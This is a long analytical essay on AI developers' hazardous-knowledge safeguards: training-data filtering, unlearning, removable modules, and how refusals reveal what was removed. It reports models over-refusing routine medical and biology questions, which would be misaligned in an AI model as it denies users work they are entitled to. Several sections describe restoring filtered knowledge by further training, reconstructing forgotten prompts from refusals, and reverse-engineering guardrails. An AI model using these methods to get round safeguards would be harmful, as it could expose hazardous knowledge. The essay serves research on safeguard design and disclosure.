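Users can see when a model refuses a request, but filtering leaves only a gap in the model's knowledge, so outsiders depend heavily on what the developer tells them. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues complained that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but none had given precise details about what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they judged whether it worked.

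Without such details, a developer's claim that it filters its data is nearly impossible to check. The claim would be true whether the developer deleted a few hundred documents or a large share of its biology articles.

The *Deep Ignorance* project shows how informative the numbers can be. In the last stage of training, a blocklist alone would remove 9.36% of the documents. When the team had a trained classifier review the documents that the blocklist had marked, the share removed fell to 4.96%. By the classifier's judgment, then, the share of the marked documents that did not need removing was

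$$\frac{9.36 - 4.96}{9.36} \approx 0.47$$

or nearly half. The classifier makes mistakes too, and the team had deliberately designed both filters to remove too much rather than too little. Still, a biologist who learned that a company filtered by blocklist alone would have good reason to ask how much ordinary science had gone with the rest.

The same team decided not to release its dataset of filtered documents, "in an abundance of caution", even though the project dealt only with proxy knowledge. This is consistent with the team's criticism of vague disclosure, because a developer can explain how it filtered, which broad categories it filtered, how much it removed and how it tested the result without publishing the target list. In their Anthropic experiment, Chen and colleagues came close to this standard by reporting their methods, error rates and test scores but not the list of names.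 However, they were describing a research experiment, not how the company filters data for the models it sells.

Summary figures would not satisfy everyone, because they don't show individual entries. If Apple had published only the number of its rules and an error rate for swear words, nobody would have learned about the ten people named Zhang. Somebody independent has to read the list to catch entries like those, perhaps under a promise of confidentiality.

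### Doctors, students and biologists

An overly broad safeguard mostly affects people with a good reason to ask. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (July 2026) tested Anthropic's model on standard medical questions. Anthropic had described its biology and chemistry classifier as aimed at knowledge that could help malicious actors, such as how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus. The refused questions looked nothing like this. Some required diagnosing inherited metabolic diseases from a routine list of symptoms and signs, and others were anatomy, physiology and pharmacology questions from the exams that medical students take every year.

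The researchers could only question the model from outside, and they say they cannot tell whether the classifier was acting far outside its stated scope or something that Anthropic had not publicly described was causing the refusals. They also point out that the refusal rates were well above the under 5% of sessions that Anthropic had reported. The two results may be consistent, because Anthropic's figure is an average over all sessions, most of which presumably have nothing to do with medicine. For the same reason, a doctor can learn little from that average about how often medical questions are refused. The study also predates the August update to the classifier, after which Anthropic measured far fewer fallbacks.

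The problem extends beyond one company. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested models from several providers on routine biology tasks and on tasks with a hidden threat. It found significant refusal rates on the routine tasks and wide differences between providers, which it takes as a sign of no consensus on how much useful research to give up for safety. It also found that refusals depend more on the wording of a request than on the biology behind it. A harmless task that contains an alarming word may be refused, while a real hazard that isn't stated in the request gets through. If so, some refusals block useful research without improving safety. *BioTIER* (2026), another test of refusals in biology, also criticizes the choice between refusing broad categories and allowing nearly everything.

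Most of this does not require publishing target lists. The first two studies measured the harm without seeing a list, by asking the models ordinary questions, but outsiders could not find the cause. A developer could help with that by confirming whether a particular refusal was intentional and by giving users a way to appeal. Approved organizations can also apply for a less restricted model, as they can with Mythos, although that is little help to a student revising for an exam.

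Publishing the rules might even leave researchers worse off, if the developer then widened its safety margin to make up for what attackers had learned. But a company that never has to explain its refusals has less reason to reduce them. A missed hazard could hurt the company far more than a customer annoyed by a false refusal, so its incentives probably favor refusing too much.

### The comparison with cryptography

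Cryptography offers a precedent for openness about how a safeguard works. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains its design. Only the key, a short piece of information that each user can change, has to stay secret. Modern cryptographers generally follow this rule by publishing their designs and inviting others to attack them. People trust a cipher largely because many experts have tried and failed to break it. By the same reasoning, AI developers should publish their filters and classifiers, because a safeguard that works only while people don't understand it is not very strong.

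However, a target list makes a poor key. If a key leaks, its owner can pick another at random and use that to protect new messages. A developer can't replace a leaked list this way, because the facts on it are still as dangerous as before, and removing an entry would only put the knowledge back into the model. The experts' selection is also valuable in itself, whereas a key is worthless without the messages it unlocks.

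There is a further difference in how the two secrets give way to guessing. A common kind of key has 128 binary digits, which allows about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities. In the earlier invented example, a developer removed 20 topics out of 10,000. The number of possible lists of that length is

$$\binom{10{,}000}{20} \approx 4 \times 10^{61}$$

so on paper the list is much harder to guess than the key. But with a good cipher, a guess that gets 127 of the 128 digits right opens nothing and gives no sign of being close. Someone guessing at a list can take the topics one at a time, which means 10,000 guesses at most if each guess gets a clear answer, and every correct one is useful by itself. A model's answers are rarely that clear, as the mistaken refusals in the same example showed. Even so, a list can leak gradually, in a way that a well-protected key does not.

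The precedent therefore supports publishing part of the system. A developer can disclose the stages of its filter, how it trained its classifier, its error rates and its test procedure, and let outsiders look for weaknesses, while keeping the entries and labeled examples private. Whether to publish the finished classifier is less clear, because it is part of the design but was trained on the examples, and anyone with a copy could see how it classifies any text.

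Cryptographers also delay publishing some findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which algorithms their December discoveries affect, and this is close to normal practice for a serious security flaw, where the finder tells those who can fix it and publishes the details later. A target list is more like a collection of unfixed flaws than the design of a cipher. But software users can usually install a fix within weeks or months, after which secrecy serves little purpose. A vaccine or treatment may take many years, and some entries on a biology list may never be safe to publish.

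## The case for never teaching the knowledge, so that a revealed list matters less

Even if some entries on a target list will never be safe to publish, a developer can try to make the list less useful to anyone who obtains it. Suppose a list of beekeeping questions leaks from a company whose model was trained on beekeeping manuals but refuses to discuss bees. Anyone who reads the list learns which refusals are worth trying to jailbreak. If the company had instead removed the manuals before training, the model would have no answers for a jailbreak to extract.

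People who favor this approach mostly have open-weight models in mind, whose weights anyone can download. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that someone with the weights can switch off an external filter, and that nobody can reliably recall a model after its release. They also accept that enough further training on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make undoing it laborious. The case for filtering training data therefore depends on how hard it is to put the knowledge back.

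### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The Deep Ignorance project, by O'Brien and colleagues, was one of the most thorough tests of this idea. The team had a language model draw up a blocklist of terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP forget set for biology. Only training documents with at least two of these terms went to a classifier for review. Fewer than 10% did, so the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training took. The stronger of the team's two filters skipped the classifier and deleted every document the blocklist had marked, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training.

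The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on the unfiltered collection and the others on filtered versions, with enough repeated or substitute text added to keep the total the same.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the WMDP questions were a flawed measure of the result, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version of the test that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the other options.

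On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but somewhat better than models treated with circuit breaking, a method developers apply after training to scramble a model's activations when the unwanted subject comes up. The filtered models showed no apparent loss in general abilities on exam questions outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading.

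### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

The advantage of filtering appeared when the team trained the finished models further on the forget set. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred training steps. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. The test went no further than that. Harmless further training made no difference to the filtered models either, but training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, so a customer who adapted a circuit-broken model for ordinary work could remove the safeguard by accident.

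O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone who can run a hundred steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training text could be the bigger obstacle, since even the harmless WMDP material was expensive to produce and truly hazardous text might be much harder to put together. But they say nobody understands well how the effort of collecting such text relates to what it would achieve.

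Other experiments have found smaller advantages. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, a filtered model needed about seven times as much further training as one unlearned with RMU to match an unfiltered model on biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deleting whole documents had only a 1.5-fold advantage over RMU for the largest models. The tenfold figure from *Deep Ignorance* comes from one set of models, one subject and a comparison with circuit breaking rather than RMU, so it does not apply to filtering in general.

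The lowest figure comes from *DETER*, where a filtered model with about a billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The researchers counted this as recovery, but a model can probably get part of the way there by picking up the articles' style and vocabulary, long before it can answer hard questions about them. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, though it does show how much a filter's apparent strength depends on the test.

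*DETER* also describes a way to strengthen the filter: keep some of the deleted documents and, at intervals during training, use gradient ascent to make the model worse at predicting them. This raised the further training needed from 100,000 tokens to 2.09 million, which is still only about 0.01% of the amount of text in the model's original training.

Models that work with biological sequences instead of language are a harder case. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving out all viral proteins made models substantially worse at tasks involving viruses but largely preserved their performance on other proteins. Further training on the excluded data restored the lost ability for less than $80 of computing. The researchers conclude that filtering "does not by itself constitute a robust safeguard" and suggest that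 developers may also have to control access to the models or the data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) warns that an adversary may be able to recover what a filter left out.

The $80 covers only computing and assumes that someone already has the excluded data. The protein models needed those data because they did not readily generalize from other virus families to the missing one. This fits with what O'Brien and colleagues suggest, that the right training material may be harder to get than the computing power.

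### Facts and tendencies

Filtering does not seem to work equally well on every kind of harmful text. Two other research groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, and some of their models were easier to trick into bad behavior than models trained on it. Both groups suggested that a model may have to understand bad behavior to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues tested one group's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to further training.

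Their explanation is that this argument applies to tendencies but not to facts. Toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests are tendencies, and neither requires precise knowledge. A scientific fact is precise, and a model can learn it only from the small share of documents that contain it. A model that has never read a beekeeping manual can still insult beekeepers using ordinary words, but it is much less likely to work out how to introduce a new queen to a hive.

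The team presents this as speculation, and later evidence fits it only partly. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, while filtering for tendencies does not. But they list some niche scientific topics among the failures, which the hypothesis does not obviously predict, since probably few documents cover a niche topic. They leave open whether filtering can separate closely linked abilities, such as attacking computer systems and defending them.

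If a model needs to understand a subject to handle it properly, a filtered model might also be hard to teach to refuse questions about it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested this on models trained without medical text, which were then taught to refuse health questions and answer everything else. Models trained without individual medical words and phrases refused new health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in other refusals. Models trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

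The researchers think that the first group learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar, which is easier than judging whether a familiar text is toxic. If they are right, a developer can use filtering and refusals together. Outsiders would still see the refusals, but a jailbreak that got past them would expose little of the filtered material.

### When the user supplies the text

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge can still use it when someone puts it in the prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, and the two safeguards together did better across the team's tests than either alone. But none of the models, including those with both safeguards,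 withstood further training combined with supplied text.

How serious this is depends on how much the model adds to the text itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that anyone who can find the text with a search tool can read it themselves, so the model probably gives them little extra help. That seems right for an expert. A novice might benefit more, since a model can explain a difficult paper and answer questions about it. A multiple-choice test doesn't measure that kind of help.

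A company that keeps its weights private could make use of the same weakness by training one filtered model and connecting it to a restricted library only for trusted users. This would serve much the same purpose as offering Fable to the public and Mythos to approved organizations, except that the model would not contain the knowledge.

Filtering therefore protects best when the material is hard to find elsewhere. Someone with a leaked target list could not use it to recover anything from the filtered model's memory, but could use it to find the texts in a good library and give them to the model.

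### Larger models

Deep Ignorance tested only one size of model, so it could not show whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Two studies from 2026 tested this by training models of many sizes, but even the largest were smaller than those in Deep Ignorance.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the largest model had 1.8 billion weights. The researchers compared two kinds of filter. A document filter has to keep or delete a whole text, so a novel with one page on swarming bees either stays or goes. A token filter can remove the page and keep the novel. They measured the effect by asking how much computing power an unfiltered model would have needed to become equally good at predicting medical text:

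$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

$C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the computing power used to train the filtered model, and $C_{\text{unfiltered}}$ is the amount an unfiltered model needs to reach the same result. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The filtered models also scored around chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, but they showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

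Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language, in models of up to 5 billion weights. As models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind unfiltered ones on the subjects they had not seen, but stayed close on everything else. The team suspects that small models improve at any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to the subject and so lose more when it is missing.

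The trend may not continue. The token-filtering researchers acknowledge that a very large model might learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear whether larger models will need more extensive filtering.

One commercial developer's experience is discouraging. OpenAI removed some of the biology-related data from the training set of gpt-oss, its open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this filter. If the filter had worked well, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini at biology, but it performed about as well as its general ability would predict.

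Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that how well filtering works may depend on how the developer does it. Developers rarely publish how much they removed, so the gpt-oss result cannot show whether filtering fails in large models or OpenAI removed too little.

### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Every filter misses some documents, and an ordinary model learns from whatever gets through. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* deals with this by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. When a training document is labeled as being about that subject, only the reserved part learns from it. When a document is clearly about something else, the reserved part is inactive, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Documents without a clear label train the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

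The advantage is that the missed documents do less damage. Once the reserved part has begun to specialize, unlabeled documents on the same subject mostly change that part too. The researchers demonstrated this by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After the removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens:

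$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

By this measure, less than 1% of what the filter had missed stayed in the model, whereas ordinary filtering would have left all of it. In a larger test, the researchers removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took 350 steps of further training, the same as with a strict filter, while a model unlearned with RMU needed only 50. The method used about 5% more computing power than normal training. But the largest model had just 254 million weights, so this is still a proof of concept.

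Roland and colleagues give each subject its own module, which the developer can switch on or off. A company could then train one model and give virologists the virology module and security researchers the cybersecurity one, instead of training a separate filtered model for each group. When the team left half the training data unlabeled, its modular models learned clearly less of the removed subjects than filtered models did. The team has not shown that this holds for the largest commercial models, and it warns that perhaps no method can separate subjects that overlap heavily.

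Strictly speaking, a developer who uses either method does teach the model the hazardous knowledge and then removes it. Unlike filtering, this leaves a complete model or a removed module that contains the knowledge itself. A company that releases only the reduced model has to guard the complete model or the module at least as carefully as its target list.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

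Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found another way to get a model that has never seen the material. They trained a model that knew English and Korean to imitate one that had only seen English. The imitation was nearly perfect, but when they trained the imitating model on Korean again, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new network, trained from random weights to imitate the same English-only model, did not have this head start. Two models can therefore give practically the same answers while one still has most of what it needs to recover the missing subject.

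A developer who wants to remove knowledge from a model usually has no version that was never trained on it. Lee and colleagues therefore unlearned Korean from the bilingual model and trained a new network on the unlearned model's outputs. The new network learned the abilities still evident in those outputs, but little of the Korean that remained hidden in the unlearned model. When the team tried to restore the Korean, the new network relearned it far more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some tests about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

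Training a fresh network is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. With $\theta$ for the model's weights and $N$ for random noise, the damaged model is

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. When $\alpha$ is zero, nothing changes. As $\alpha$ rises, less of the old model survives and the repair, in which the damaged model learns to imitate the undamaged one, takes longer. At its strongest, this matched the resistance of a perfectly filtered model for 60 to 80% of the computing power.

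It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. Results on WMDP were less impressive. The treated models resisted relearning better, but their general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, a tradeoff similar to that of other methods. The team thinks this happened because it used very little text for the repair.

### What a leaked list is still worth

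All of these methods start from a target list, and the developer still has that list after training. Filtering keeps one model from answering the questions on it, but anyone who reads the list can look for the answers in a library, through a search engine or from another company's model that learned the subject. The attention hazard that worried Bostrom is therefore much the same whether or not the developer's own model knows the answers.

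If the list consists of documents, it can also help someone restore the knowledge. In the Deep Ignorance project, the same collection supplied both the blocklist terms and the text used in attempts to restore the knowledge. If the main obstacle to restoring knowledge is finding good training text, a developer's file of deleted documents could remove much of that obstacle, so keeping the file private also protects the filtered model.

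The filtered model may also show roughly what is missing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* trained simple classifiers on the activations of filtered models. These could tell medical text from other text almost as well as classifiers trained on an unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. This suggests that a filtered model can help identify a broad subject without identifying the entries within it, although the experiment was about controlling the model and did not test whether anyone could reconstruct a list.

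Filtering also makes mistakes in the list harder to correct. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier two months after launch without retraining the model, but a developer who finds that a filter missed something or deleted too much may have to retrain the model from scratch. Casper and colleagues note that developers may discover such errors only at the end of a long training run. That is a good reason to have other experts check the list before training starts, which means showing it to more people.

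## What refusals and classifier decisions reveal to someone who can only ask questions

Someone who never sees a target list can still try to work out what is on it by questioning the model, which is all that most users of commercial models can do. Published experiments differ widely on how well this works. In one, researchers reconstructed most of the questions that a model had unlearned. In another, guessing from the model's text was barely better than chance. Much of the difference seems to come from how a model behaves when asked about a removed subject, since a refusal is easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer.

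### Asking a model what it refuses

To measure how much of a model's list of refused topics an outsider can recover, researchers need to know what is on the list. Rager and colleagues used Tulu-3-8B, a small open model whose developers published the data that taught it to refuse. They used the 36 topics covered in that data to compare their own search method, which needs more than text-only access, with asking the model to list the topics it refuses.

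The paper's abstract says the search method found 31 of the 36 topics within 1,000 prompts. The body gives a recall (the share of true topics found) of 0.83, which corresponds to 30 topics and matches the total in the paper's breakdown by category. The discrepancy is too small to matter. Simply asking found 28 topics, a recall of 0.77, with fewer prompts.

Both approaches found all sixteen topics that concern harm, in categories such as malicious uses, misinformation and privacy. The other twenty topics are requests that the model should turn down for different reasons, for example because they are incomplete or treat it as a person with preferences of its own. The search method's entire advantage came from two of these twenty, subjective questions and requests for kinds of output that the model cannot produce, and nobody would want to keep either secret.

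Text-only access was enough to recover every harm-related topic, but these were broad topics rather than specific questions, and someone who had never used the model could probably have guessed most of them. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about what chatbots refuse, so Tulu's answers could reflect that text as much as its own refusal training. Wrong guesses also don't lower recall, so a list of every sensitive subject would have scored a perfect 1.

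Simply asking the model worked less well where the answer was harder to guess. In Rager and colleagues' test on DeepSeek-R1, it missed the political refusals that their search method found. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that asking mostly reveals the refusals people already expect. For hazardous knowledge, those are the categories that developers announce anyway. Asking is much less likely to reveal the individual questions that would help an attacker.

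### Telling that a model has unlearned something

An outsider who doesn't know whether a developer removed anything from a model has to find that out first. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning leaves signs in a model's output even when the questions are unrelated to the removed subject. They trained a classifier to distinguish the outputs of original models from those of the same models after unlearning with RMU or NPO. The abstract reports that the classifier was over 90% accurate on unrelated questions and that unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

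"Output" here means both the text that the model writes and its activations just before it generates each word. Someone with text-only access cannot see the activations, where the signs are especially clear, according to Chen, Pal and colleagues' conference poster. Paper Notes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the paper, gives the following accuracies for RMU from text alone, where guessing would score about 50%.

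| Model | Questions on the removed subjects | General exam questions | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 79% | 68% |
| Yi-34B | 94% | 96% | 87% |

For the smaller Zephyr-7B, answers to general exam questions identified the unlearned model with only 54% accuracy. When the unlearning method was NPO, however, text alone identified it almost every time, because NPO does more damage to the model's writing overall. The headline figure of 90% therefore holds for text mainly when the model is large or the unlearning badly damages its writing. An earlier abstract of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) limited the claim of over 90% accuracy at every model size to questions about the removed subject.

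Chen, Pal and colleagues had both versions of each model, so they could label every answer with the version it came from. Someone questioning a commercial chatbot usually couldn't do this, and would have to train a classifier on other models and hope that the same signs appeared in the chatbot. When the team tested its classifiers on models they weren't trained on, most worked reasonably well, according to Paper Notes, but one trained on Llama-3.1-8B did not. Those tests used activations, so they don't show how well a classifier that reads only text would transfer. And if few models have unlearned anything, even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms, for the same reason that most refusals in the earlier example were mistakes.

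Even a perfect detector would show only that the developer removed something. Chen, Pal and colleagues warn that knowing this could encourage people to try to recover it. That worry is reasonable for a company that removed something quietly, perhaps after a legal demand, but it matters much less for one that advertises its safeguards against biological weapons.

It is harder to hide which subject was removed with a method like RMU. According to Paper Notes, unlearned models often become incoherent when asked about what they have unlearned, so anyone who happened to ask about the subject would notice.

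### Reconstructing the forgotten questions

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (September 2026) reports the most successful experiment with text-only access. The researchers could ask a limited number of questions and read the answers, but they could not see the model's weights, its word probabilities or the original version. They did have the retained questions, which are questions from the same dataset that the model had not unlearned.

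The researchers tested three unlearning methods that teach a model to refuse, on three models with seven or eight billion weights each. In every test, the model had unlearned some of what it knew about one entity, such as a person, or about the relation between two entities. The researchers found the right entity or pair every time, then tried to reconstruct the unlearned questions about it. The table shows the average results for the three datasets.

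| Dataset | Names to choose from | Share of forgotten questions found | Share of reconstructed questions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 71 | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL | 24 | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 223 | 87% | 58% |

The last column is easy to overlook. Suppose a model has unlearned 20 questions, and an outsider does as well as the TOFU average. They would find about $20 \times 0.873 \approx 17$ of the 20, but their list would contain about

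$$\frac{20 \times 0.873}{0.576} \approx 30$$

questions in all, and 13 of those would be wrong. The researchers consider this acceptable from an attacker's point of view, since a false entry only adds a question that the model never unlearned, while a missed entry leaves part of the secret hidden. This is fair if checking an entry costs nothing. Someone choosing between laboratory experiments would mind the false entries a good deal more. "Right" is also a fairly generous standard here, because a language model judged whether a reconstructed question had the same topic as a real one.

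Good unlearning scores did not protect the forgotten questions from being reconstructed. Developers usually test unlearning by asking those questions and comparing the answers with the original ones, which does not measure whether the questions can be recovered. With NPO on the PISTOL data, the new answers had zero overlap with the originals, so the unlearning looked perfect, yet the researchers reconstructed 96% of the forgotten questions.

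A refusal can breach privacy when the question itself is the secret. If a medical assistant answers most questions about a patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal reveals what the hospital wanted to hide. With hazardous knowledge, the answer is usually more dangerous than the question. An attacker who used refusals to work out a blocked question would know where to look, but would still have to find the answer elsewhere.

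### Why the test was easier than a real case

Several conditions made the task easier. Most of the data were invented, and the forgotten name was always one of a few dozen or a few hundred that also appeared in the retained questions. Those questions also had the same form as the forgotten ones. Someone who has a quiz that asks the same thirty things about each of 199 beekeepers can easily write most of the quiz for a 200th. The researchers acknowledge that the task would be substantially harder if the forgotten name never appeared in the retained data.

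In a field of science, unlike in this quiz, nobody has a set of harmless questions that differ from the hazardous ones only in a name, and the most sensitive questions may be ones that nobody outside the developer has thought to ask. A real list is also longer and could run to thousands of questions, as WMDP does, while the researchers had models unlearn at most two entities. With two entities instead of one, they always ranked the right ones above the others but couldn't always tell how many there were. In one TOFU test, they got the number right in only four of nine runs, and the share of forgotten questions they found fell to 59%.

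Mistaken refusals protected the models less than one might expect. In the PISTOL tests, the models also refused questions close to the forgotten ones. As a result, the simplest approach, asking every possible question, identified the right pair in only 89% of runs. The researchers' own method asked far fewer questions and succeeded every time. Extra refusals therefore make an outsider's work harder without necessarily hiding the target. The paper describes a dilemma for developers who rely on refusals. A model that refuses only the target reveals what the target is, while a model that refuses much more becomes less useful and may still show a detectable boundary between the questions it refuses and those it answers.

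### A refusal compared with a wrong answer

All of these results come from models that refused. *FUMA* (Mou, Deepak and colleagues, 2025) tested models that gave plausible wrong answers instead. A guess based on the text of these answers picked the forgotten question out of five 22.5% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

The two experiments also differ in other ways, which makes them hard to compare directly. The models in *FUMA* had each unlearned a single question, and the guess came from a language model reading the answers once rather than from a method built for the purpose. But there is good reason to expect wrong answers to reveal less, because language models often make mistakes anyway. An expert might notice that an answer about queen bees is wrong, but would have trouble telling whether the developer had caused the error or the model had never learned the subject properly.

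Refusals are much easier to recognize. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models word their refusals, found that 90% were explicit. None of the models hedged, and they put a softening explanation before the refusal only 3% of the time. People tend to turn down requests less directly. Refusals this explicit are easy for an outsider to count.

Differences between the unlearning methods in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* fit this explanation fairly well. NPO and DPO, which trains a model to prefer a refusal to the original answer, spread refusals widely. The researchers found 94% of the forgotten questions with NPO and 97% with DPO, but over 40% of their reconstructions were wrong. LUNAR pushes the model toward the state it is in when it doesn't know something. With LUNAR, they found only 78% of the questions, but more of their reconstructions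 were right. A weaker version of their search identified the name every time on two of the models but only half the time on the third. The failures were concentrated in LUNAR, which had made the third model refuse forgotten questions the same way it refused unfamiliar ones.

The researchers say that, ideally, a defense would prevent an outsider from telling from a model's answers whether a question was in the forget set. They think varying the wording of refusals would probably not be enough, because an outsider can ask repeatedly and look at what the answers mean. They leave the design of a better defense to others.

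Data filtering might come closer to this goal without special effort. A model that never read about beekeeping has no refusal that would reveal the missing topic, and it may answer a question about hives much as it answers any other question outside its knowledge. But a large gap in otherwise good knowledge can still look odd. A doctor would have become suspicious fairly soon of the filtered model that described bone cysts as bacteria.

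### What a classifier's decision gives away

The user normally sees only whether a safety classifier blocked a request, so each decision reveals very little. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If a classifier blocks a share $p$ of all requests, one decision carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

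bits, which is never more than one. In the earlier example with 10,000 topics, 219 of which led to a refusal, $p$ is about 0.022 and each decision carries about 0.15 bits. Because most of those refusals are mistakes, only about 0.01 bits concern whether the topic is truly on the list.

Each answer reveals very little, but the information accumulates. There were about $4 \times 10^{61}$ possible lists, so identifying the right one takes about 205 bits. Asking about all 10,000 topics would supply about 100 bits, roughly half of what is needed. An outsider would know much more than before but still couldn't write down the list.

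The calculation also overstates what an outsider could learn, because it treats the target list as a set of separate topics that they already have. A classifier learns from rules and examples where to draw a line between allowed and blocked text, so questions can reveal only the line's approximate position. Someone who mapped it carefully could discover which subject worried the developer but not which questions, as with refusals that cluster within a safety margin.

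Whether a model refuses a question also depends as much on its developer as on the danger. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 biology research prompts to 19 models in May 2026. The prompts came in sets of three that described the same task but differed in how much concern the biological target would raise. One model refused 0.1% of the prompts and another refused 94.6%. If one company's model refuses a question that another company's model answers, the refusal is weak evidence that specialists consider the subject dangerous.

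An outsider learns the most from the model that best separates risky prompts from harmless ones, and little from a model that refuses nearly everything or nearly nothing. On the study's measure of separation, where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, Grok 4.20 scored highest at 0.787, although it ranked only seventh in how often it refused. A safety tester would want to see this separation, but unfortunately so would someone trying to infer a target list.

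Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that outsiders can use a commercial guardrail's responses to approximate its behavior. They suggest that developers watch for patterns of questions that look like probing, withhold or obscure replies to anomalous requests, and change their policies over time, but they don't test these countermeasures.

Monitoring seems the most promising defense, because inferring anything detailed takes many questions. The researchers who reconstructed forgotten questions allowed themselves 500 to 5,000 queries per test, far more than most people would make about one subject. But legitimate testing looks similar. Weidener and colleagues asked each model 705 biology questions, counting five repeats of each prompt. A developer that automatically blocked such patterns would also block people checking whether its safeguards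 are too broad, so it would need a way for testers to identify themselves. Obscured replies would be worse for testers, who might unknowingly publish wrong results. Frequent policy changes would make results outdated and leave ordinary users unsure what to expect.

An outsider who wants only the broad categories does not need to question a model. Anthropic named the areas its classifiers cover when it launched Fable 5, and *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, its help page for an older model, states that that model's filters target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Questioning a model is worthwhile only for learning details within the categories, and single decisions reveal least about those details.

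### The wording of a block notice

AI companies can choose how much to explain when they block a request. Anthropic sends software developers a notice with a category and an explanation. Spokes Wiki's *Claude API*, a third-party summary of the company's documentation, lists "cyber" and "bio" among the categories and notes that harmless work in these areas can trigger a refusal. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers to read these details and retry the request on another model.

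A label as broad as "bio" adds little to what Anthropic has already published. With it, an outsider knows that a refusal came from the biology classifier rather than some other rule or the model itself, which makes each refusal slightly better evidence. But honest users benefit much more. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a language model runs a long series of research steps automatically, one refusal can stop the whole series. With a clear notice, the software can pass that step to another model or a person. Without one, the researcher may spend hours looking for a fault in their own program.

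A notice can also be less specific. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier, separate from Anthropic's, that checks images for suspected child sexual abuse material. When it blocks a request, the software returns only a general label for prohibited content. The label hides nothing here, because the same page explains what the classifier looks for. But if a system used the same label for several classifiers, outsiders couldn't tell from it which one had blocked the request.

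For hazardous knowledge, a sensible compromise is probably a fixed message that names the broad category and offers a way to appeal, but does not identify the words or rule that caused the block. A fixed message reveals less than an explanation written for each request, because it doesn't change with the details of the question. Existing refusals may already be close to this. In *RefusalBench*, automated judges assigned the same reason, safety policy, to 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models. Weidener and colleagues consider this consistent with a small set of standard templates.

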